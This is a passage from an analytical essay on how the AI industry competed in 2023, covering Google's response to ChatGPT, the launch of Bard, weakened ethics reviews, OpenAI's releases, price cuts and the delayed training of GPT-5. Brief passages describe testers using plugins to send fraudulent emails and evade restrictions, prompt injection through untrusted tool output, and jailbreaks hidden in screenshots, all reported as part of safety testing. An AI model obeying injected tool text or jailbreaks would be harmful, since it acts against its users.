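Mistakes could also hurt Google's reputation. At a company meeting in mid-December, employees asked whether ChatGPT was a missed opportunity for Google. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, which quotes CNBC's report of the meeting. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to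 ChatGPT* adds that Google's executives worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong.

Google's executives said less about advertising, which had brought in $208 billion in 2021, or 81% of Alphabet's revenue. Search ads earn money when people click on them, and a chatbot that answers directly gives people less reason to click. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a competing startup, told Grant and Metz, the reporters who broke the code red story, that Google had a "business model issue" because people who got perfect answers would not click on ads.

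These motives became a legal question in October 2023, during Google's antitrust trial over its search business. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reported that the Justice Department argued Google had been far ahead in this technology and had kept it back for fear of losing its monopoly. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that Google had thought it "not quite yet responsible" to release the technology because of false and toxic answers. Both sides had an interest in their version, since proof that Google had deliberately delayed progress would have helped the government show harm to consumers, and Google needed a more innocent explanation.

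Google's later behavior counts against a purely ethical explanation. The chatbot it released in March 2023 used a version of LaMDA and still made things up, so the danger to users remained. But competitive pressure had grown, and ChatGPT had shown that the public would put up with a chatbot's mistakes. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said in 2025 that ChatGPT's launch had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*.

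The government's version also has a problem, because if Google had been holding back a finished product, it would presumably have released something better than it did. Pichai said that Google might have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" if OpenAI had not gone first, but that it still had many problems. In a 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, he called the internal version of LaMDA "a lot more toxic".

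Google co-founder Sergey Brin was more critical of the company, telling a Stanford audience that it had "messed up" by underinvesting in AI and not taking it seriously enough (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). He also said Google was "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

Fear of embarrassment probably explains most of Google's delay, since it fits both the company's caution before ChatGPT and its sudden change afterward. Google also had little reason to hurry while its advertising business was profitable, which is consistent with Arrow's argument that monopolists have less incentive to innovate.

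### What Google changed in December and January

Google began responding before the public heard about it. Its Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to review the company's AI projects. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the panel after the launch that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation group, was there and told her staff that Walker's message was "This is the company priority", according to a recording that The New York Times reviewed. Dean, who was on the panel, was telling employees that Google would move conservatively at about the time its leaders were deciding to speed up.

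Grant and Metz reported that Pichai had "upended the work of numerous groups" to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved people from research and other departments to work on new AI products until its annual conference in May. They included staff from Trust and Safety, which normally protected users from harmful products.

Google kept some of its caution. A memo described the company's problem as how to release advanced AI without harming users or society, and Google considered limiting early versions to 500,000 users, according to Li, in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*.

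Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from running the company in 2019, returned for several meetings in December 2022 at Pichai's invitation. They reviewed Google's AI plans, approved some of them and suggested ways to add chatbot features to search. The New York Times reported the meetings on 20 January 2023, in an article republished by Khaleej Times. The newspaper had also seen a slide presentation describing Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with a chatbot. Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts on the day the article was published.

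The presentation also described changes to the review process. A "Green Lane" would speed new AI products through fairness and ethics checks, and development teams would do some of their own reviews. Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to accept. For chatbot search, it would prioritize accuracy and safety, but for other products it would try to reduce problems such as hateful or false content rather than prevent them. The slides listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks.

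### Bard and the $100 billion mistake

Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft unveiled the new Bing. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that Google would open Bard to "trusted testers" first and to the public in the coming weeks. Bard initially ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, so it did not show what Google's best model could do. The lightweight version needed much less computing power than the full model, which let Google serve more people.

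In an advertisement for Bard, someone asked what new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a child about. According to South China Morning Post's *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*, Bard replied that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so years earlier.

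On 8 February, Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value, and its shares fell as much as 9% during the day. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, attributed the fall to Bard's wrong answer and to a disappointing event Google held that day, which fed worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft. The Conversation noted that Microsoft's shares rose 3% around the same time.

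This seems to confirm what Dean had told employees about reputational risk, because ChatGPT often made similar mistakes without doing OpenAI much harm. But investors were also punishing Google for looking slow. If they thought a competitor was about to take over search, delaying Bard several more months to make it more accurate might not have reassured them.

Google asked employees to test Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February an employee posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard because it was "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

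On 21 March, Google began opening Bard to people in the US and UK who signed up. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* called it "an early experiment", admitted that Bard had got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong, and said the company had limited the length of conversations. OpenAI had similarly presented ChatGPT as a "research preview". Some employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had concluded the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

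### Complaints about weaker ethics reviews

Bloomberg based its April 2023 investigation on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google workers. The workers said Google had told staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products not to get in the way of AI tools in development. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. In December 2022, Gennai told her group that child safety still had to reach 100%, but that "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, might need only 80% or 85% for a launch.

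The most serious complaint concerned Bard. In March, two members of Gennai's group recommended blocking its release because they thought it was not ready. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed this recommendation from their report and played down the risks.

Gennai replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with added safeguards and disclaimers. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to release it.

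Gennai and her critics disagree about whether she made Bard look safer than her reviewers thought it was, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing both versions. But her last point largely supports the complaint that Google had weakened its reviews. By her account, calling a product an experiment meant the people who knew most about its risks could no longer advise against releasing it.

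Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that worked on it. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google's slides are strong evidence that it sped up its reviews. The evidence that this made Bard more dangerous is weaker, because it comes mostly from staff who were unhappy with the decision.

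Some of these problems predated the code red. Google had forced out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in late 2020 and early 2021, after a dispute over research. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were still almost entirely voluntary outside certain areas.

In March 2023 Microsoft laid off what remained of one of its largest technology ethics teams, although it said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics. That month Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that worrying about problems the company could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error".

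### From Bard to Gemini

Bard got Google into the market, but the company needed a much better model to catch up with GPT-4. On 20 April 2023 it merged Google Brain with DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) noted in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that people inside the company had typically seen DeepMind as a group whose ideas might not be directly useful in Google's products.

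In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Dean became chief scientist, and the first major project he would help lead was "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models". These models, which work with images and sound as well as text, became Gemini. Hassabis wrote in his own announcement (Google DeepMind, 2023) that the group needed "to work with greater speed" and to simplify how it made decisions.

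At its conference on 10 May, Google introduced PaLM 2, a language model that replaced LaMDA in Bard. It opened Bard to over 180 countries and announced more than 25 products and features that used PaLM 2. It also showed a version of its search engine that wrote its own answers. Google was more careful with the search version because search was the business it most needed to protect. In October, that version was still a limited, opt-in trial in the US, India and Japan.

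Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 and put a mid-sized version into Bard that day. It held back Gemini Ultra, the largest version, until 8 February 2024, saying it needed to finish safety tests. Liedtke (2024) reported that Google was also dropping the Bard name and releasing a Gemini app for phones. Google was willing to delay its best model by two months even when it was behind, but the reason may just as well have been an unfinished product as caution.

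### Anthropic, Meta, Baidu and xAI

Anthropic spent 2023 raising the money it would need to compete. In early February, the press reported that Google had invested about $300 million in it. When Pichai announced Bard, he named Anthropic as a customer of Google's cloud business. Anthropic raised another $450 million in May, Amazon promised it up to $4 billion in September, and Google promised up to $2 billion in October. By helping to fund a competitor, Google gained another way to challenge OpenAI if its own models fell short.

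Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. Within about a week somebody leaked the models online, and anyone with suitable computers could then run and modify them. On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, which most companies could use commercially without paying. Neither generation was as good as GPT-4, but both gave developers a free alternative for easier tasks.

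Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March, two days after GPT-4's release. The demonstrations were recorded, and Baidu's shares fell. The company had to wait for government approval and opened the chatbot to the general public only on 31 August.

Elon Musk founded xAI in March, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. By 19 April, he was raising funds for the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023). He announced xAI in July, and the company released its first chatbot, Grok, to a limited number of users in November.

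### Whether ChatGPT started the race

In many accounts, ChatGPT started a race between AI companies, and the strongest evidence for this comes from Google. Within about four months of ChatGPT's release, Google had reassigned staff, brought back its founders, sped up its reviews and released a chatbot that some of its reviewers wanted to stop. Google's leaders, its employees and its opponents in court all agreed that competition made the company change course.

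The Justice Department had the timing slightly wrong, though. It argued, in Alba and Nylen's summary, that the code red followed publicity about Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing. But Grant and Metz had reported the code red in December, before OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft in January and the launch of the new Bing in February, so ChatGPT alone was enough to alarm Google.

The main objection is that companies were already building large language models before ChatGPT. By November 2022 Google had LaMDA and PaLM, Anthropic had trained Claude, and Meta had given researchers a model about as large as GPT-3. Baidu had been developing its Ernie models since 2019. On this view, ChatGPT changed what companies were willing to release much more than what they were researching. Bard fits this view well, because Google built it from LaMDA, which it had announced in 2021.

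Rivals responded on a larger scale after the first few months. Google merged two research groups that it had kept apart for nine years, and Pichai said that both the merger and the start of Gemini came after ChatGPT. Investors promised Anthropic several billion dollars, much of which would pay for computing power to train new models. Neither would probably have happened on the same scale in 2023 if chatbots had remained a research topic.

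A better objection is that something else would soon have had the same effect. Satya Nadella had seen GPT-4 in summer 2022 and was already pushing every Microsoft product team to adopt AI. OpenAI planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 with or without ChatGPT. Either GPT-4 or a chatbot in Bing would probably have alarmed Google by the spring.

ChatGPT may therefore have brought the race forward by only about three to six months. This does little to help OpenAI's case, because the other likely triggers for the race also used OpenAI's technology. OpenAI could say that it only joined a race that was coming anyway if Anthropic or Google had been likely to release a popular chatbot first. But Anthropic was deliberately waiting, and Pichai's "few months" is a guess about Google, which had already judged one chatbot too risky and kept another from the public for more than a year.

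### How soon OpenAI had a real challenger

The companies that responded to ChatGPT took a long time to produce models as good as OpenAI's. Gemini Ultra reached the public a little over fourteen months after ChatGPT and almost eleven months after GPT-4, and Claude 3 followed a few weeks later. Pichai seems to date Google's recovery even later. In a 2025 interview published by The Singju Post, he called Gemini 2.5, released that March, two years after GPT-4, "a real breakthrough" that was "at the frontier".

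Google took even longer to threaten OpenAI's commercial lead. Its Gemini chatbot had 900 million regular users by May 2026, more than twice as many as a year before, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Altman declared his own code red over Gemini in December 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

OpenAI could not know in 2023 how long this would take, but it could see much of what Google was doing. It could read about the code red within three weeks of launching ChatGPT, and about the 20 planned products a month later. In February, a Google employee told Fortune (2023) that the company had shortened its AI timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly". The same article quoted a prediction that the competitors would release better models every six months and might stay evenly matched.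 Google also announced its merger, along with the plan for new multimodal models.

The rival products OpenAI could try were much less impressive. Bard was clearly worse than GPT-4 in March 2023, and Claude 2 was still behind in July. OpenAI therefore had good evidence that Google was in a hurry and had enormous resources, but no sign yet that Google could match GPT-4. From May it also knew that Google was training Gemini. OpenAI could reasonably have expected a serious challenger within a year or so, which is roughly what happened, but it could not rule out one arriving by the autumn.

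Google took ChatGPT seriously almost at once and still needed more than a year to produce a comparable model, so Altman's later remark that Google could have "smashed" OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023 does not fit very well. Google's cautious trial of AI search does support his explanation that it was slow to put its advertising business at risk. But Google probably could not have overtaken GPT-4 much sooner just by trying harder, because it was already reorganizing its research and training a new model as fast as it could.

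Google's products were still well behind OpenAI's in 2023, so OpenAI's public lead was safer than it probably looked from inside the company. But from the beginning of that year, OpenAI had reason to think its largest rival was trying to catch up. OpenAI had helped create this threat, because its launch of ChatGPT had pushed Google to release products and speed up its research.

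## OpenAI's product releases and price cuts in 2023

OpenAI kept up its pace of product releases while its rivals were behind. Between February and early November 2023, it made a significant release or cut its prices about once a month. However, it held back some features, partly over safety concerns and partly because it was short of chips.

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's announcements, including its *ChatGPT release notes*. The last column lists launches by American rivals since the previous entry. Plugins are add-ons that let ChatGPT use other companies' services, and Code Interpreter lets it write and run programs.

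| Date in 2023 | OpenAI's release | Rival launches since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan at $20 a month | None |
| 1 March | GPT-3.5 for developers at a tenth of the earlier price | Google announces Bard (6 February); Microsoft's new Bing (7 February); Meta's LLaMA (24 February) |
| 14 March | GPT-4, for subscribers and developers on a waiting list | Anthropic's Claude (same day) |
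| 23 March | Plugins, browsing and Code Interpreter, for a small group | Google opens Bard (21 March) |
| 12 May | Plugins and browsing, for all subscribers | Google's PaLM 2 (10 May) |
| 13 June | Price cuts for developers | None |
| 6 July | Code Interpreter, for all subscribers; GPT-4 for all paying developers in the same month | None |
| 28 August | ChatGPT Enterprise, for large companies | Anthropic's Claude 2 (July); Meta's Llama 2 (18 July) |
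| 25 September | Image and voice features | None |
| 6 November | GPT-4 Turbo, custom versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, and lower prices | xAI's Grok, for a limited group (early November) |

### Whether OpenAI was reacting to rivals

The average gap between these dates is 31 days, and the longest is 53 days, in July and August. The table doesn't show the pattern one would expect if OpenAI had been coasting, which is a long lull that ended in a rush to answer a rival.

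Four of the ten dates (1 March, 23 March, 12 May and 6 November) fall within a week after a rival's launch. Just under a fifth of all days in this period did, so chance alone would produce about two. The difference is too small to mean much, and it depends on which launches one counts.

OpenAI had also prepared most of these releases in advance. On 1 February, it said in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) that it would soon open a waiting list for developers who wanted to use ChatGPT's model, so the March release was not a response to LLaMA. When OpenAI announced plugins, twelve companies had already built one, and testers inside and outside OpenAI had attacked the system. That work must have begun before Google opened Bard, two days before the announcement. OpenAI could still have chosen the day of a finished release with a rival in mind.

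Some of OpenAI's closest competition came from Microsoft, which sold products based on the same models, so OpenAI's lead in models gave it little protection there. Browsing and plugins put ChatGPT on a par with the new Bing, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023). Neowin noted that ChatGPT Enterprise came a few weeks after Microsoft announced Bing Chat Enterprise.

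OpenAI could release products quickly and still be cautious about more powerful models. Most of these releases made GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 cheaper, easier to use or able to do more, and in early 2023 OpenAI had not begun training GPT-4's successor. A company could reasonably decide that a phone app or a business subscription needs much less testing than a new frontier model. But the releases suggest that the lack of a close rival did not make OpenAI relaxed about its business.

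### The price cuts

OpenAI charges developers by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Input tokens are the text a developer sends to the model, and output tokens are the text the model writes. The table gives prices per thousand tokens.

| Date in 2023 | Model | Old price | New price | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | GPT-3.5, input and output | $0.02 | $0.002 | 90% |
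| 13 June | GPT-3.5, input | $0.002 | $0.0015 | 25% |
| 13 June | Embeddings model | $0.0004 | $0.0001 | 75% |
| 6 November | GPT-3.5, input | $0.0015 | $0.001 | 33% |
| 6 November | GPT-4 Turbo compared with GPT-4, input | $0.03 | $0.01 | 67% |
| 6 November | GPT-4 Turbo compared with GPT-4, output | $0.06 | $0.03 | 50% |

An embeddings model turns text into lists of numbers, which developers use for tasks such as search. OpenAI announced a 75% cut to the price of its embeddings model in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), so the old price was four times the new one.

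During 2023, OpenAI cut GPT-3.5's input price by 95% and its output price by 90%. A developer who sent GPT-4 a thousand tokens and got five hundred back paid 6 cents in March. The same request cost 2.5 cents with GPT-4 Turbo in November, 58% less. GPT-4 Turbo could also take in more than 300 pages of text at once, and OpenAI described it as more capable than GPT-4.

OpenAI's prices were already falling before it released GPT-4. Metronome, a billing software company, gives GPT-3's launch price in June 2020 as $60 per million tokens. By early 2023, OpenAI's best model before GPT-4 cost a third of that.

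OpenAI cut GPT-3.5's price three times in 2023 but did not offer a cheaper GPT-4 for almost eight months. Rivals had models that could compete with GPT-3.5 but nothing as good as GPT-4. It looks as if OpenAI cut prices only where it had competition, though a shortage of chips explains the pattern at least as well. GPT-4 had a waiting list until July, and a lower price would have made it longer.

### Why a leader would cut its prices

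OpenAI attributed the price cuts to lower costs. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, the company said it had reduced the cost of running ChatGPT by 90% since December and was passing the savings on to developers. It gave similar reasons in June and November.

The March cut is not evidence that OpenAI felt threatened, because even a monopolist might lower its price when its costs fall. Suppose a seller loses 2% of its sales for every 1% it raises its price. Its most profitable price is then twice its cost, so if the cost falls by 90%, the best price falls by 90% too. If customers respond differently, a monopolist may keep more of the saving, but it will usually still cut its price somewhat.

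MarTech's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT API at very low prices* suggested that the March price might be a "loss-leader to ward off potential competitors", meaning a price below cost. The company's statement about costs doesn't settle this, because costs can fall by 90% and still be higher than the price, and OpenAI did not publish what a thousand tokens cost it.

Low prices could win developers early, even if they could not keep rivals out. A developer who has built a product around one company's model has to rewrite and retest parts of it to change supplier. By November, OpenAI had two million developers and 100 million weekly users, according to Gizmodo (2023). OpenAI's claim that employees at more than 80% of the 500 largest American companies had taken up ChatGPT is less impressive, because *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) explains that the figure was based on accounts registered with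 company email addresses.

Wanting more training data doesn't explain OpenAI's price cuts for developers, because on the day of the largest cut it stopped training on their data unless they agreed to it. It made the same promise to Enterprise customers. Data better explains why OpenAI kept ChatGPT free, since it could train on those conversations unless the user turned off chat history, an option it added in May.

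Altman also seems to have wanted cheap AI for its own sake. In spring 2023 he met privately with about 20 people, and Raza Habib, head of the software company Humanloop, published an account of the discussion. A copy saved in Readwise, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, lists a cheaper and faster GPT-4 as OpenAI's top priority for the year and driving down "the cost of intelligence" as a general aim. According to Fortune (2023), Humanloop took the account down at OpenAI's request. The account is secondhand, but OpenAI did release a cheaper GPT-4 that November.

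Most likely, costs fell quickly and OpenAI used the savings to grow instead of to profit. That made sense even without a close rival, although the prospect of one made it more valuable to win developers early.

### Plugins and browsing

OpenAI introduced its riskier features in stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) reported that testers had found ways to use unprotected plugins to send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and misuse information sent to the plugins. OpenAI added safeguards and gave access to a small group first. Code Interpreter ran programs in an isolated environment without internet access.

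OpenAI moved through the release stages quickly, opening plugins to all subscribers after seven weeks and Code Interpreter after fifteen. In June it offered developers a way to connect its models to their own tools. It acknowledged that text from an untrusted tool could trick a model into taking actions the user had not asked for, and advised developers to ask users for confirmation before a model did anything with real consequences.

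In March, OpenAI had also stopped reviewing developers' products before they launched. It said that better automated monitoring had made this possible. That may be true, but monitoring finds misuse after a product is in use, while a review can prevent some of it.

On 3 July, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's browsing feature, less than two months after offering it to all subscribers. It said the feature could show content in ways it did not want, such as reproducing a web page's full text when a user asked for it. OpenAI kept browsing off until 27 September while it fixed the problem, leaving ChatGPT for twelve weeks without a feature that Bing offered. The problem mainly affected publishers, who could lose readers and might sue, so OpenAI probably acted more from legal and commercial caution than from concern about dangerous AI.

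### The six-month wait for image input

The clearest case of restraint is OpenAI's slow release of GPT-4's ability to understand pictures. OpenAI demonstrated it on 14 March but gave it to only one partner, Be My Eyes, an app that helps blind people. Subscribers began to get it on 25 September, more than six months later.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes how GPT-4's image feature was tested before its wider release. Be My Eyes tested it with nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people from March to early August, and had 16,000 testers by September. Testers reported that the model sometimes made basic mistakes with great confidence, and one said it had described a menu item that was not there. More than a thousand other people tried the feature over three months, and OpenAI studied samples of their requests from July and August for attempts to identify people, get medical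 advice or solve CAPTCHAs.

Faces were the hardest problem. OpenAI researcher Sandhini Agarwal told The New York Times that the model could identify some public figures, according to Biometric Update. The company also worried that the model might produce inappropriate descriptions of people's faces, such as judgments about their gender or emotions. By July, the Be My Eyes app had stopped describing faces to at least one blind tester, Deccan Herald reported. Many testers had asked for these descriptions because sighted people get the same information by looking.

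OpenAI trained the model to refuse to identify people, and it refused more than 98% of the time in the company's own tests. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* confirms that the public version would not name even famous people or say whether two pictures showed the same person.

Users could also hide forbidden requests in pictures of text. To test this, OpenAI turned known jailbreaks into screenshots. It also tested screenshots of requests the model should refuse, and with an additional refusal system it reached its "internal target" of refusing all of them. OpenAI had published no such target for GPT-4's text version. It did not say whether missing the screenshot target would have delayed the release, but the target is still better evidence of deliberate caution than a general statement about months of safety work.

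Besides caution, a shortage of chips contributed to the delay. It held up several plans, including image input, according to a summary of Altman's spring discussion quoted in Parekh's *OpenAI “is heavily GPU limited at present”*. By July, Microsoft's Bing was already accepting users' photos, with faces blurred to prevent identification, according to FindBiometrics' *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities* (2023). OpenAI could presumably have blurred faces too, so the problem with faces alone does not explain the last two months of the delay.

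Competition also seems to have affected when OpenAI released the image feature. In September, The Information reported that OpenAI was "racing" to release it before Google launched Gemini, which could also work with images. Google had just given a few outside companies access to Gemini. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the situation, but OpenAI did go on to release the feature before Gemini launched.

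If the report is right, this is the best evidence from 2023 that OpenAI timed a release to beat a rival, though the launch of ChatGPT is stronger evidence. Gemini did not come out until ten weeks after OpenAI's image feature, so OpenAI may have had more time than it thought, as it did when it rushed out ChatGPT.

There is no evidence that OpenAI cut its safety tests short to beat Google, and by September the tests had been running for six months. But the model was still inconsistent about hate symbols and sometimes gave wrong answers about medical scans, and OpenAI warned people not to use it for medical purposes. OpenAI repeated its case for gradual release in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), adding that this approach would prepare people for more powerful systems. Safety concerns and scarce chips probably both delayed the release, and Google's Gemini probably helped prompt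 it.

### Too few chips

The shortage of chips also held back products that carried little extra risk. According to The Decoder's *Great news for Nvidia*, the shortage delayed a version of GPT-4 for longer documents and limited developers' ability to fine-tune models. In July, OpenAI gave all paying developers access to GPT-4 and said in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would raise their usage limits "depending on compute availability". It also planned to retire older models, partly to make better use of its computers.

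On 14 November, OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT Plus subscribers because its developer conference eight days earlier had attracted more users than it could serve. "The surge in usage post devday has exceeded our capacity," Altman wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023). Quartz reported that ChatGPT had also suffered outages and abnormally high traffic in the days after the conference, which raised questions about its security.

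OpenAI paused paid sign-ups because the many features it had announced at once attracted more customers than it could serve, not because it had become more cautious. It kept releasing features during the pause, and a week after closing sign-ups it made voice conversations available to all free ChatGPT users.

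## The decision not to start training GPT-5 in early 2023

OpenAI released products quickly in 2023, but it was slow to begin training a successor to GPT-4. It finished pre-training GPT-4 in August 2022 and first announced that it had started training another frontier model 21 months later, in May 2024. In that time, Altman said several times that the company was not training GPT-5. He did not present this to the US Senate as a precaution, although it looks like the restraint that some people hope for from a leading company.

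### The pause letter and OpenAI's promises of caution

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from new technology, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Fortune (2023), the signers wanted the pause to be "verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it. They wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies would not agree to one.

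Only a month earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had written that it was becoming "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of our models" as they got closer to AGI. It expected that coordination between developers "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important, if only to give society time to adapt. It also said that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems, and the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit how fast their computing power grew.

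OpenAI did not say when that point would come. The pause letter quoted the passage about independent review and replied that the time was now. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar complaint in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He imagined ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. In an extract published by RealClearBooks (2023), he wrote that OpenAI did not "plan to stop doing normal AI company stuff in the present".

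The criticism is fair, because OpenAI named no event or test result that would make it slow down. But a long gap between models was not clearly the cautious choice by OpenAI's own reasoning. In the same document, the company repeated its argument for gradual releases, and a very large jump after two years without a stronger model would fit poorly with that argument.

### Altman's replies

Altman answered the letter on 13 April 2023, by video at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not, and won't for some time," he said, according to Gizmodo, and he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect. He also objected that the letter ignored safety issues raised by what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. The Decoder (2023) pointed out that his denial conflicted with a February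 analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley, but nothing OpenAI has disclosed since suggests that the denial was false.

At a Senate hearing on 16 May, he was asked whether he would support a pause. He said OpenAI was not training "what will be GPT-5" and had no plans to do so in the next six months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He thought audits, red teaming and safety standards mattered more than a pause of fixed length, and asked what the companies would do when a six-month pause ended. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and would need to pause, but he did not yet see "something that would stop us from training the next model".

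Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, testified beside him. Marcus told the senators that about 27,000 people had signed it and that he supported it "spiritually, not literally". He preferred to pause the deployment of new systems until their developers had made a good case that they were safe. A deployment pause would have affected OpenAI's business immediately, while a pause in training would have barely changed its plans.

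In June, Altman said the company was "nowhere close" to starting on GPT-5, according to The Decoder. By 13 November, three days before the six months were up, he had told the Financial Times that work on the model was under way, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). The main training run had apparently not begun, because in a copy of the interview on Today in the Markets, Altman says OpenAI could only guess at the model's abilities "until we go train that model".

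OpenAI's plans therefore already met the letter's central request. A six-month pause from late March would have ended in late September, well before the company intended to train anything stronger than GPT-4. Agreeing to the pause would have required little sacrifice from OpenAI and might have held back rivals that hoped to overtake GPT-4. Altman may have refused because he thought the idea was badly designed, or because he did not want to accept outside inspection or set a precedent for later pauses. His refusal left OpenAI free to change its plans, which makes them much weaker evidence of restraint than a commitment that others could enforce.

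### Arrakis, the model OpenAI abandoned

OpenAI did train another large model in spring 2023. Its engineers had begun work on the model, code-named Arrakis, in late 2022. The Information reported that they wanted a model that would make ChatGPT cheaper to run. Success would also have shown Microsoft how quickly OpenAI could produce one model after another, which was useful while the companies were finishing their $10 billion deal.

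Arrakis was supposed to be about as capable as GPT-4. It used a "sparse" design, in which only some parts of the model work on any given input, so each answer needs less computing power than in an ordinary "dense" model, where every part works on every input. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly canceled "Arrakis", its more efficient GPT-4 level AI model*, the team realized soon after training began that the model was not performing well enough. They spent a month trying to fix it before OpenAI's leaders canceled the project. The design had worked in early tests, and it was unclear why it failed in the larger model.

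The researchers then turned to making a faster version of GPT-4. The failure of Arrakis disappointed some Microsoft executives, according to *OpenAI's winning streak falters with reported failure of 'Arrakis' project* (Meyer, 2023).

Arrakis was not meant to be stronger than GPT-4, so Altman's statements about GPT-5 were still true and the pause letter would not have prohibited the project. But OpenAI's next large training run after GPT-4 was meant to save money rather than extend its lead. A company that expected a rival to overtake GPT-4 within months would probably have had different priorities. On the other hand, a model that used less computing power per answer would have freed chips for research, and OpenAI chose the project before it knew how much ChatGPT would cost to run or how strongly Google would respond.

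### Reasoning research and preparations for GPT-4.5

OpenAI's researchers were also working on models that reason through a problem at length before answering. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that this work helped explain the long wait after GPT-4. He said OpenAI had found the new approach "over the last one and a half, two years", which puts its start between February and August 2023. The approach led to o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024.

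Chen was promoting a new model and had an interest in explaining why it had taken so long. But o1 was an important change in method, and researchers must have spent much of 2023 on it or on work leading up to it. An outsider looking only for a larger GPT model would have missed this progress.

Preparations for a larger model also started sooner than Altman's answers might suggest. In April 2025, OpenAI published a video in which staff discussed how they made GPT-4.5, the next model in the GPT series. According to *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, Deciphr AI's notes on the video, one of them recalled that the project began "basically two years ago or so", when they knew they had "a big new cluster coming online" (a cluster is a large group of chips connected to work on the same task). That would be around spring 2023, about when Altman told the MIT audience that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 for some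 time.

The staff said they worked on the project for about a year before training began. They ran trials to reduce the risk of failure and studied which improvements would still help in a much larger model. Specialists in machine learning and in computer systems spent six to nine months designing the model and its training system together. On that schedule, training would have started around spring 2024. This fits with OpenAI (2024), which announced on 28 May that the company had "recently begun training its next frontier model". OpenAI did not name the model, but the timing fits, so it was probably GPT-4.5.

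Altman could truthfully tell the Senate that OpenAI was not training a successor, even though his staff were preparing one, and nobody at the hearing asked him about preparations.

### The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. The table compares that gap with other intervals between OpenAI's models. GPT-4o was a faster and cheaper model that could work with text, images and sound.

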